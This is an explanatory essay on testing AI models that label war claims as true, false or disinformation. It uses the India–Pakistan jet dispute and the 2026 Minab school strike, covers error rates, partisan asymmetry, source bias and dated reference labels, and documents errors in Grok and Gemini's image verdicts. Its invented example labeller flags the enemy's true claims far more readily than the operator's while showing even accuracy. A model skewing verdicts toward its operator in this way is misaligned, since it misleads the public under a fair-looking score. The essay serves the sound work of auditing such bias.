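# Evaluating how AI models judge contested claims in wars and international disputes

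## What a disinformation label asserts and how its errors are counted

A language model can read a claim about a war and label it true, false, disinformation or unresolved. Governments and the public both use models for this. In Ukraine, Osavul and Mantis Analytics, two start-ups founded in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion, use language models to find hostile narratives online. Both work with government agencies, including the National Security and Defense Council, according to the Global Governance Institute's *How Ukraine uses AI to fight Russian information operations* (2024). Ukraine's minister of digital transformation announced the Mantis platform, as Espreso TV reported in *AI-powered Mantis Analytics platform developed in Ukraine to detect fake news*. On X, users ask Grok, the site's AI assistant, "is this true?" *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of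 more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Suppose a defence ministry at war runs such a model and publishes a list of the claims the model marks as disinformation. An outsider, such as a journalist or an allied government, would learn little from reading the list about whether to trust it. Many of the entries may well be enemy falsehoods that the model correctly marked, and the list leaves out every claim the model did not mark. The outsider needs to see how the model labels the ministry's own false claims, and true claims that embarrass the ministry. From here on, "labeller" means the model under test, and "operator" means the body that runs the model and can change it, which in this example is the ministry.

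### Three assertions in one word

Anyone who calls a claim disinformation asserts that the claim is false, that someone behind it knows it is false, and that this person means to deceive. A claim can meet some of these conditions without meeting all three, and the philosopher Don Fallis (2015) gives examples in *What Is Disinformation?* When the Chicago Tribune printed "Dewey Defeats Truman", the headline was false but the editors believed it. When the Onion, a satirical newspaper, ran a story about Al Gore sending his infant son into space, the editors knew it was false but did not mean to fool anyone. In a third case, a liar tells the police that a friend is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is elsewhere, but the friend really is there. The liar means to deceive the police but has told them the truth by accident. Wars produce all of these cases, including rumours that frightened residents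 pass on in good faith and parody accounts that foreign newspapers take seriously.

Fallis defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading, so a literally true statement can qualify. For example, a government that reports only the enemy's atrocities and not its own may mislead readers without printing a false sentence. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether flagging such a statement is an error, and official definitions differ. The open textbook chapter *Disinformation* quotes the British government's definition, which requires deliberate creation and an intent to deceive, and one it credits to UNESCO, which covers harmful false or misleading content "irrespective of motivations".

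A model can check the first of the three assertions, falsity, if evidence exists and the model can access it. The other two, knowledge and intent, are about the speaker. Evidence for them could be an internal order, a private message that contradicts the public statement, or a record of the speaker repeating the claim after a correction, but a labeller that receives a single sentence has none of these. *The Problem of Disinformation* (Hayward, 2024) makes the same distinction, arguing that an inquiry into whether a proposition is false cannot determine whether someone spread it on purpose or by innocent mistake. Osavul's software looks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that pose as unconnected people. Coordination is some evidence of a campaign, but people can also coordinate to spread the truth, so it isn't evidence that a claim is false.

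*Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) uses verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and groups misinformation and disinformation together because the intent behind the claims PolitiFact rated false is not observable. An evaluation that takes its answers from such data can test whether a claim labelled disinformation is false, but not whether it was intended to deceive.

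A case from May 2025 shows how a disinformation label can be wrong. On 7 May, during fighting between India and Pakistan, the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that Pakistan's military had shot down an Indian fighter jet. India's embassy in Beijing told the paper to verify its facts before "pushing out this kind of disinformation", as The Tribune reported in *Verify facts before pushing out disinformation*. The embassy also pointed to a government fact-check which, according to Deccan Herald's *Operation Sindoor* (2025), found that pro-Pakistan accounts were sharing a picture of an Indian jet that had crashed in 2021. About three weeks later General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff, confirmed that India had lost jets in that night's clashes, according to The Wire. The fact-checkers were right about the photograph, but the embassy was wrong to dismiss the loss. Readers could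 not tell from the posts whether anyone at Global Times or the embassy knew better at the time.

### Five kinds of contested claim

Some claims are easier to check for falsity than others. In *Case of Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed the punishment of journalists, activists and ordinary citizens who had spoken against the invasion of Ukraine. Russian authorities had treated five quite different kinds of statement as false information.

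| Kind of claim | Example from the case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Bombs hit an art school in Mariupol where people were sheltering | Imagery, wreckage, survivors' accounts |
| Who did it | Russian troops committed the massacres in Bucha and Borodyanka | Unit records, intercepted calls, forensic work |
| How many | 4,300 Russian soldiers died in the first three days | Burial, hospital and army records |
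| What the law calls it | Russia unleashed a war of aggression | The facts, plus a legal rule and someone entitled to apply it |
| Why, or whether it was justified | The operation's goal is something other than protecting the region's population | For motive, internal documents at best; for justification, no evidence by itself |

Questions about events, culprits and numbers have answers, and the traces left behind are evidence that bears directly on them. This is true even if investigators cannot get access to the site or the death toll remains approximate for decades.

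A legal description requires a judgment beyond the facts. Two lawyers can agree on every fact about an air strike, including the target, the warning and the number of dead, and still disagree about whether it was lawful. If a court later rules, an evaluator can adopt the ruling, but the evaluator's judgment then rests on the court's authority. The dispute over whether to call the fighting in Ukraine a "war" was of this kind. Russian officials did not deny that Russian forces were fighting there, but they insisted on the name "special military operation". The European Court of Human Rights described that name as a semantic choice that appeared intended to make the hostilities look smaller.

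Motive is a kind of fact, though it is hidden and leaders often have several motives at once, while justification is a moral judgement. The communications scholar Gregory Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, argues that claims in political conflicts are part of narratives and moral frameworks that verification alone cannot resolve. That seems right for claims about justification but too pessimistic for claims about who fired a missile. A labeller should abstain on a claim that a war is just, either by declining to give a verdict or by answering that the matter is unresolved. Answering "false" is overreach, whichever side benefits.

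A single sentence can combine several kinds of claim. Aleksandra Skochilenko, an artist in St Petersburg, replaced supermarket price tags with messages about the war, one of which stated that the Russian army had bombed the Mariupol art school with four hundred people inside. That message contains claims about an event, a culprit and a number. If the number were wrong, a labeller that marked the whole sentence false would also reject the other two claims. An evaluator therefore has to split such sentences before scoring them. Splitting also matters because the parts become clear at different times. General Chauhan, for example, confirmed that India had lost jets but refused to say how many, and called Pakistan's figure of six "absolutely incorrect".

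### Where the right answers come from

Scoring a labeller requires a reference label for each claim, which is the verdict the evaluation treats as correct. Russian prosecutions show why it matters who supplies that label. Since March 2022, Article 207.3 of Russia's Criminal Code has punished "knowingly false information" about the armed forces. When the Moscow City Court tried the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza, it cited a General Staff document as proof that his statements were false. According to that document, Russia was not at war with Ukraine and had used no prohibited methods. The European Court of Human Rights found that, across the cases about alleged war crimes and civilian casualties, the domestic courts likewise made no attempt to assess accuracy and relied exclusively on official denials. If an evaluation used those verdicts as reference labels, a labeller could get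 a perfect score by always agreeing with the General Staff.

The reference labels must therefore come from someone other than the operator or its enemy. According to Asmolov, each side in the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Gaza wars has its own fact-checking ecosystem, including state-backed projects such as Russia's "War on Fakes", which endorses claims that fit the official account and dismisses the rest as manipulation.

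### Two ways to be wrong

Once every claim has a reference label, the labeller can make two mistakes. It can let a false claim pass, or it can flag a true one. Two rates keep track of them:

- detection rate = false claims flagged ÷ all false claims
- false-alarm rate = true claims flagged ÷ all true claims

Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are necessary, because a labeller that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Fact-checkers' verdicts, the usual test material, measure the false-alarm rate badly because they cover few true claims. Wack and Warren point out that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of those from Snopes, another American fact-checker, are "true" or "mostly true". Fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful and publish mainly when they have something to refute. The claims that social media users question seem more evenly split between true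 and false. Grok gave clear verdicts on 19,042 posts that X users had questioned, and rated 51.4% of them true. Those verdicts may be wrong, though Perplexity's matched 84.2% of the "true" ones in a sample of posts where it could reach its own verdict.

Research datasets have the same gap. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets* (Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 75 of them and looks closely at the 36 that consist of short claims. Three of the 36 contain no true claims, so nobody can compute a false-alarm rate from them. Only one of the 75, a set of 804 news articles about Syria, is about a war.

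*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) provides an example of how this affects a score. It includes a check of a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, against 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts. The model scored each claim for how misleading it was, and the researchers treated scores above 0.86 as "false". At that threshold, the model caught 92.3% of the false and mostly false claims, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the true and mostly true ones. Its accuracy was still about 89% because 1,958 of the 2,159 claims were false or mostly false. Flagging every claim would have given an accuracy of 91%.

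### The same table for two sides

Claims in a war can also be divided by whether they help the operator's side or the opponent if people believe them, regardless of who made them or whether they are true. General Chauhan's admission was opponent-favouring from India's point of view, although he is an Indian general.

Take an invented test with 200 claims of each sort. Of the operator-favouring claims 60 are false, and of the opponent-favouring claims 120 are.

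| | Operator-favouring | Opponent-favouring |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60 | 120 |
| – flagged | 30 | 114 |
| – missed | 30 | 6 |
| True claims | 140 | 80 |
| – flagged | 7 | 24 |
| – cleared | 133 | 56 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 85% |

The ministry could publish its labeller's accuracy figures in good faith. The labeller is right on 163 of 200 operator-favouring claims and 170 of 200 opponent-favouring ones, so if anything it does better on the opponent's. Another common measure, the share of flags that are correct, looks just as even, at 81% for operator-favouring claims (30 of 37) and 83% for opponent-favouring ones (114 of 138).

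The labeller's error rates differ between the two sides. It flags 30% of true claims that help the enemy but only 5% of true claims that help the ministry, and it misses 50% of false claims that help the ministry but only 5% of those that help the enemy. Accuracy is still level across the two sides because it counts misses and false alarms together, and the labeller's errors are mostly misses on the ministry's side and mostly false alarms on the enemy's. The 30 missed falsehoods on the ministry's side and the 24 flagged truths on the enemy's side all help the ministry, so 54 of the labeller's 67 errors favour it.

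Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, helps to say what kind of fault this is. It separates the ability to tell true from false from the readiness to raise the alarm. Write z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

- ability: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- reluctance to flag: c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

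For operator-favouring claims d′ is 1.64 and c is 0.82. For opponent-favouring claims d′ is 2.17 and c is −0.56. The labeller is somewhat better at telling true from false among the enemy's claims, but the sign of c has flipped: it needs a lot of persuading to flag a claim that helps the ministry and very little to flag one that helps the enemy. (The calculation assumes that the labeller's scores for true and for false claims follow normal curves of equal width, which real scores may not.)

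The ministry might defend this by arguing that in a war a missed falsehood does more harm than a false alarm. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, or Hybrid CoE (2024), drew a similar lesson from Ukrainian practice, which was to act fast because "contemplation must not paralyze efforts to fight back". *Information hazards as activity and content* sets such a duty to act against a duty to be diligent before accusing a speaker of intent. Reasonable people will weigh these duties differently, but a preference for speed is a reason to flag readily on both sides, and this labeller does so on only one. Some gap in error rates can arise without favouritism if one side's claims have a higher base rate of falsehood, but the ministry would need to demonstrate that.

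Evaluators need to report abstentions in a separate row. If they count "unresolved" as "not flagged", or drop those claims from the test, a labeller can improve its figures by abstaining on the ministry's own falsehoods.

### Calibration, partisan asymmetry and source bias

Many labellers state a confidence with each verdict. A labeller is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The table of outcomes omits confidence, so calibration has to be tested separately, using the stated confidences. A well-calibrated labeller can still be unfair. The labeller in the example is right on 83% of all 400 claims. If it stated 83% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set and within two percentage points on each side's claims, but it would still flag the enemy's true claims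 at six times the rate of the ministry's.

Partisan asymmetry is a difference in the labeller's error rates between operator-favouring and opponent-favouring claims. The two-sided table tests for it, using true and false claims from both sides. A ministry that tests its labeller only on enemy falsehoods learns just one of the table's four rates, the flattering 95%. False claims that help the home side are not hard to find. Chopra (2026), in *Narrative war*, reported for the news agency AFP that supporters of both sides were flooding social media with falsehoods in the first days of the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The test also needs a fair number of claims. With 140 true claims on one side and 80 on the other, the 25-point gap in the false-alarm rate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. With a tenth as many claims, the margin would be about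 34 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

A labeller shows source bias when changing the named speaker changes its verdict more than the speakers' records of accuracy justify. Some attention to the speaker is sensible, since a spokesman who has lied ten times deserves less credit. The two-sided table cannot isolate source bias, because enemy officials mostly say things that help the enemy, so a labeller biased against enemy speakers will produce much the same figures as one biased against enemy-favouring content. A swap test can separate the two by giving the labeller the same claim twice, attributed once to an Indian general and once to a Pakistani one, and comparing the answers. Ordinary benchmarks may even reward source bias. At least one of the claim collections that Thibault and colleagues examined took its reference labels from the reputation of the source, so a labeller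 can score well on it by judging the source and ignoring the claim.

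## The Minab school strike: judging claims before the facts are settled

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. Many reports called it a girls' school, though boys had classrooms on the ground floor. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Bombs had begun falling on Tehran earlier that morning, and school staff were already phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press reconstruction *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out. People abroad had to judge the strike from pictures and official statements, and some asked chatbots for help.

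### Genuine pictures and fakes of the same event

An aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves appeared within days. Grok placed it in Jakarta in 2021, and Google's Gemini placed it in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake. Researchers established that the photograph was genuine by comparing it with satellite images, photographs of the graves from other angles, and video. The roads and walls around the plot must match those in a satellite image, and an earlier satellite image of the same ground should show no graves. Other angles and video make forgery harder because a forger would have to fake the same scene several times without contradictions. The Associated Press also describes drone footage, circulated by Iranian state media, of workers digging a grid of small, identical graves.

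Grok made similar mistakes with other genuine material from the school. A viral post claimed that a video of the ruined building came from Peshawar in Pakistan, where terrorists attacked a school in 2014. Grok also wrongly linked the video to Peshawar, according to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026). Other users accused the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE of presenting a picture of a 2021 attack in Kabul as one from Minab. Grok wrongly confirmed that the picture was old, repeated that answer for hours and called the news reports a hoax, according to the European Broadcasting Union's round-up *AI on the frontlines*. RTVE's fact-checkers noted that Grok was accepting claims from accounts that offered no evidence.

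Fake images of the same event were also spreading. A British member of parliament was among those who shared an image of parents leaning over body bags at the children's funeral. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, sent it to Siwei Lyu, a specialist in media forensics, who found that several burial shrouds had identical faces on them and that other portraits were smeared. The account behind the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had shared an AI-generated photo "symbolically". Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both called the image real when Full Fact asked them. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Google's SynthID detector, which looks for a hidden mark that Google's image generators leave in their output, showed that the picture was made with Google's AI.

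Readers could not judge evidence by whether Iranian officials had published it, because that rule would have led them either to accept the schoolbag or to reject the graves. Judging by outlet does not work either. Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency released a genuine video of an American missile that became central to working out who had fired, but it also posted what appear to be AI-generated portraits of children who really had died, according to Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties. The fake funeral image also illustrated a funeral that took place. A labeller therefore has to separate "this picture is authentic" from "this event happened", and an evaluator has to score them as two claims.

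### Who fired the missile

Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel. Israel reportedly denied responsibility on 1 March, and the American military said it was investigating. On 4 March DW still considered the accusations impossible to verify independently, though some circumstantial evidence was already public. The Guardian had reported on 3 March that the school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that the timing matched the first American and Israeli strikes. A false claim that the Guard had admitted to the strike was also circulating.

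On 5 March Reuters, citing two unnamed officials, reported that American military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible for the strike. Two days later President Trump told reporters that Iran had done it and that Iranian weapons had "no accuracy whatsoever", according to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026).

Mehr's video, released on 8 March, shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Guard base while smoke already rises from around the school. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, confirmed the location, and the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The video does not show a missile hitting the school, so the case against the United States still needed evidence linking the attack on the base to the damage at the school next door. On 11 March, the New York Times (2026) reported that satellite images and verified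 videos indicated that a precision strike had damaged the school at about the same time as the attack on the base. Munitions experts who work with Airwars have also identified remnants photographed at the school as parts of a Tomahawk.

Also on 11 March, the Times, Turse and NHPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) all reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States at fault. One of Turse's sources described a "targeting error" in which Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used outdated coordinates for a building that once belonged to the base. The three reports can't be counted as independent evidence, since the newsrooms may have spoken to the same officials. However, the physical evidence, which did not depend on those officials, supported the same conclusion.

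The official position hardly changed. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He conceded that the incident "correlated" with an American strike but would not accept responsibility. In June senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*). Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." On 13 July more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

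Three days later CNN reported that investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that as of early July nobody had ordered the intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays both points and one source's more innocent explanation, that such a review could not run alongside the independent investigation.

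In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Iran's state broadcaster PressTV led its report, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), with another detail from the review, that American officials knew within hours that their military was responsible. In July an American official had given the Associated Press a milder account, in which the military knew at once that it had struck the area but took time to verify Iran's claim that a school had been hit.

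A UN fact-finding mission announced on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes, so it is hard to dismiss as a mouthpiece for Iran. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. It also covers Bloomberg's October report that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold back the Pentagon's own report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

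### How many died

The reported death toll changed for months. On the day of the strike, Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead and the governor of Minab reported 51 students killed. By that evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that there were at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. By the next day, an education ministry official put the toll at 149 students, and state media soon settled on 168 people. American reports in March used "at least 165" (NHPR) and "at least 175" (Turse), while Bloomberg Government reported about 180 in May. CNN, in a text carried by Egypt Independent, attributed a still higher count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media.

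On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month foetus. Airwars, working from names, puts the toll at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. The UN mission's figure is at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). A range of 156 to 168 covers the best-documented counts. The prosecutor's revision deserves some extra weight because it made his own side's accusation slightly smaller. But his government did not change its messaging. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup that summer wearing pins that read "#168", and in July Iranian officials were still giving a toll of more than 175, according to Stewart and Ali.

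### Dated labels and two scores

A reference label for a claim like these is fair only if it has a date. For each claim, the evaluator records the exact wording, the day the labeller answered, the evidence public on that day and the verdict that evidence supported. "Unresolved" has to be a possible verdict. The table applies this method to six claims about Minab.

| Claim | 4 March | 12 March | 1 October |
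|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on 28 February destroyed the school | True | True | True |
| An American missile hit the school | Unresolved | True | True |
| An Iranian missile hit the school | Unresolved | False | False |
| At least 120 children died | Unresolved | Unresolved | True |
| Exactly 168 people died | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| The strike was a war crime | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

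The last claim stays unresolved because it is a legal description, and a fact-finding mission's standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than a criminal court's.

The hardest choice is when to move the second claim out of "unresolved". By 8 March, anonymous officials had said they thought American responsibility was likely, and a public video showed a Tomahawk hitting the building next door. Careful people could disagree about whether that was enough. The evaluator should write down a rule for changing the label before looking at any of the labeller's answers. A workable rule would require two independent kinds of evidence, such as physical traces and testimony from insiders.

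Waiting for an official admission would be a bad rule, because the accused government could keep a claim unresolved for as long as it liked. Under that rule, the claim that an American missile hit the school would still have been unresolved in October, more than seven months after the strike. Airwars ignores what the warring governments say about responsibility when it grades a strike. It lists the American strike as "likely" and would change that to "declared" only after an official statement.

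The evaluator then scores each answer twice, once against what could be known on the day and once against what emerged later. Suppose three labellers answer on 4 March. One answers that the United States did it, which was premature on the day and right in the end. One answers that Iran did it, which was premature and wrong. The third answers "unresolved", which was correct on the day and gives the later score nothing to mark. (If a labeller states a confidence as well, the evaluator can grade a premature guess more finely.)

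Using only the later score would reward luck. A labeller that attributed every explosion to the United States would get full marks on Minab, and so would one that repeated whatever Iranian officials said. Using only the first score, and asking only in the first week, would reward a labeller that always answers "unresolved". Asking again on 12 March would expose this, because by then "unresolved" was too cautious. With enough incidents, the evaluator can also measure how long the labeller takes to accept a claim once the evidence supports it, and compare the delays for operator-favouring and opponent-favouring claims. This can reveal bias even in a labeller that never states a falsehood, for example if it takes a month longer to accept reports of its own side's mistakes than of the enemy's.

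Evaluators have to save the answers at the time. A model questioned in October can search October's news, and a newer model may have learned the outcome in training, so evaluators can't use either to find out what a labeller would have answered on 4 March. Google's response to a trial by Full Fact had this problem. Since February 2026, Full Fact has been putting neutrally worded questions to several chatbots just before it publishes a fact-check, and again afterwards. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact's articles were available by then, and Full Fact had already found that chatbots often corrected themselves by citing those articles.

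The evidence list also depends on who runs the labeller. If the Pentagon's own labeller could read strike records, it might have been wrong to answer "unresolved" on 4 March, while Grok would have been correct to give the same answer.

Secrecy can also distort the test set. In November 2026, American officials told NBC News that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its recent strikes on Iran (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*). Claims about undisclosed strikes will tend to stay unresolved longer, so an evaluator who discards unresolved claims will end up with fewer claims that embarrass whichever side hides more. Iran restricts evidence too, and families in Minab feared retribution for speaking to foreign media. The evaluator should therefore report how many claims about each side remain unresolved.

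### The inference that American models protected the American side

American companies make both Grok and Gemini, and both chatbots' mistakes about the graves made an American strike easier to doubt. This may not reflect a pro-American bias, because fact-checkers caught Grok making other mistakes in the same war, and those did not all favor the same side.

| What the picture was | Grok's answer | Side the error helped |
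|---|---|---|
| Graves at Minab (genuine) | Jakarta, 2021 | United States and Israel |
| Video of the ruined school (genuine) | Peshawar, 2014 | United States and Israel |
| Photograph of the destruction (genuine) | An old picture | United States and Israel |
| AI-made image of the children's funeral | Real | Iran |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Real | Iran |
| A 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia | Tel Aviv under Iranian attack | Iran, arguably |
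| A fire in Glasgow | Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv | Iran, arguably |

Three of the seven errors helped the American and Israeli side and four helped Iran, if exaggerating the damage in Tel Aviv counts as helping Iran, since it could also win sympathy for Israel. Gemini's errors were similarly mixed. It misplaced the graves, but one of its models also accepted the fake funeral and another accepted the human chain.

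This count does not prove that Grok is even-handed. The seven errors are only those that fact-checkers happened to catch and publish, and Full Fact reports how many errors it found but not how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its trial. The same weakness undermines the accusation of bias. If each error were equally likely to help either side, three errors would all help the same side one time in four. Even in a proper sample, six errors out of six would have to help the same side for that chance to fall below one in twenty.

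A single answer is also weak evidence because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The best demonstration comes from the earlier war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, an American policy group, collected Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June and used an OpenAI model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. The lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that almost half of these were about misinformation and verification. The large sample shows only what Grok was posting about, since the researchers assessed accuracy by looking closely at a handful of cases.

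In one of them, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before X displayed a community note, a correction written by other users, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed the damage at Ben Gurion, or 34% including replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute, and some replies cited captions reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" that did not appear in the video. Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of its first known appearance and used it 67 times to reject the video, though a few later replies still described the footage as real.

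Someone who asked Grok once about that video before the note appeared had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a wrong answer, and someone who wanted a screenshot of a particular answer could keep asking until Grok gave it. Even if a far more reliable chatbot erred independently in only 5% of replies, there would be an over 99% chance that at least one of a hundred people asking would get a wrong answer to screenshot. The 312 replies measure Grok's consistency on one video well, but they don't measure how often it is right about war videos in general, let alone whether it favours a side.

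The June cases also suggest that errors like those over Minab may have a more ordinary cause, which is that chatbots rely on the text circulating around a picture. When asked about another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok supported its wrong answer with reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that were accurate about the war but could not show that the video was real. In the Minab case, false posts were already tying genuine pictures to Peshawar and Kabul. A chatbot that relied on such text would make both kinds of mistake without preferring a side. If one side's supporters posted more, however, its errors could still favor that side, which would count as partisan asymmetry.

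Chatbots can also withhold a verdict. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about a claim that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In all of them, Grok said it could not verify the claim. NPR asked other chatbots about an image that was supposedly from the June war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said it was not, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Anthropic's Claude said it could not authenticate the image either way, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). A similar answer about the graves would have been defensible until researchers published their checks.

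To run the two-sided test on pictures, an evaluator would have to match each side's pictures for age, subject and amount of news coverage, and ask about each one many times. Photographs of funerals in Israel after Iranian missile strikes could be matched with those of the graves at Minab. The evaluator should also ask who fired, since none of Grok's seven errors was about that. A model that favored the American side might still answer "unresolved" about Minab in April while accepting weaker evidence that Iran was responsible for another strike.

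## How often professional fact-checkers agree with one another

An evaluator can build reference labels for the Minab strike from satellite images, missile fragments and months of reporting, but few tests of labellers involve that much work. Most take their reference labels from verdicts that professional fact-checkers have already published, so errors in those verdicts become errors in the test. Researchers have no answer key for the fact-checkers, but they can measure how often two of them reach the same verdict on the same claim. If the two often differ, at least one of them is often wrong, though they may both be wrong even when they agree.

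### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims as true or false. Each calls 90 of them false, and they agree on 88. That sounds close, but two people who each called 90 claims false at random would agree on about 82. Both would answer "false" on 81% of claims (0.9 × 0.9) and "true" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

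- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The two fact-checkers both call 84 claims false and 4 true, and they split on the other 12. They therefore agree on only 4 of the 16 claims that at least one of them calls true. This is a problem for measuring a labeller's false-alarm rate, which depends entirely on true claims.

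Real collections of fact-checks are about as lopsided as the example. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 fact-checking organisations publishing in English rated only 8% of claims true. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses 214,646 fact-checks from 51 languages, and 4.3% of their verdicts were "true" or "mostly true". The small OpenAI model that matched PolitiFact on about 89% of claims has a kappa of only about 0.40.

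Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on the mix of claims. If the two fact-checkers had each called 50 claims false and still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists label imbalance among the factors that affect them and recommends reporting confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreement along with the score.

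### Comparing verdicts after publication

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker column. PolitiFact rates statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", while the Post awards one to four Pinocchios. The two outlets overlapped on only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less in the middle of the scale, around "Half True" and "Mostly False".

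A draft of the study attracted mocking headlines in 2017 because it reported that 14 of 70 statements received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, pointed out that neither outlet had called a claim true when the other called it false. The draft had split both scales in half, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. In four cases, for example, PolitiFact had rated a statement "Mostly False" and the Post had given it two Pinocchios. The draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52.

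Poynter's figures also show that the percentage of overlap depends on which outlet you start from. The 71 shared claims in the draft made up 30% of the Post's 240 checks but only 6% of PolitiFact's 1,135.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, took 513 statements from Donald Trump's first term that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse and searched for them in the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading claims by Trump. The database lacked 116 of them (22.6%), although the Post had set out to record everything false that he said. The two outlets' severity ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where the maximum is 1. The researchers reported that the outlets agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true at all. Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True" appeared in the Post's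 database.

That last result is weaker than it looks because the database contains only statements that the Post judged false or misleading. If the Post had checked a statement and found it true, the researchers would have counted it as one the Post did not select. Some of the 22.6% could therefore be disagreement about truth. The search for the 64 true statements also relied on exact wording, so it could have missed a paraphrase. A separate comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org found no conflicts, but Snopes had covered only 8 of the 100 PolitiFact statements in the sample and FactCheck.org only 21. Even if fact-checkers disagreed about 13% of claims, a sample of 21 would contain no conflicts about one time in twenty.

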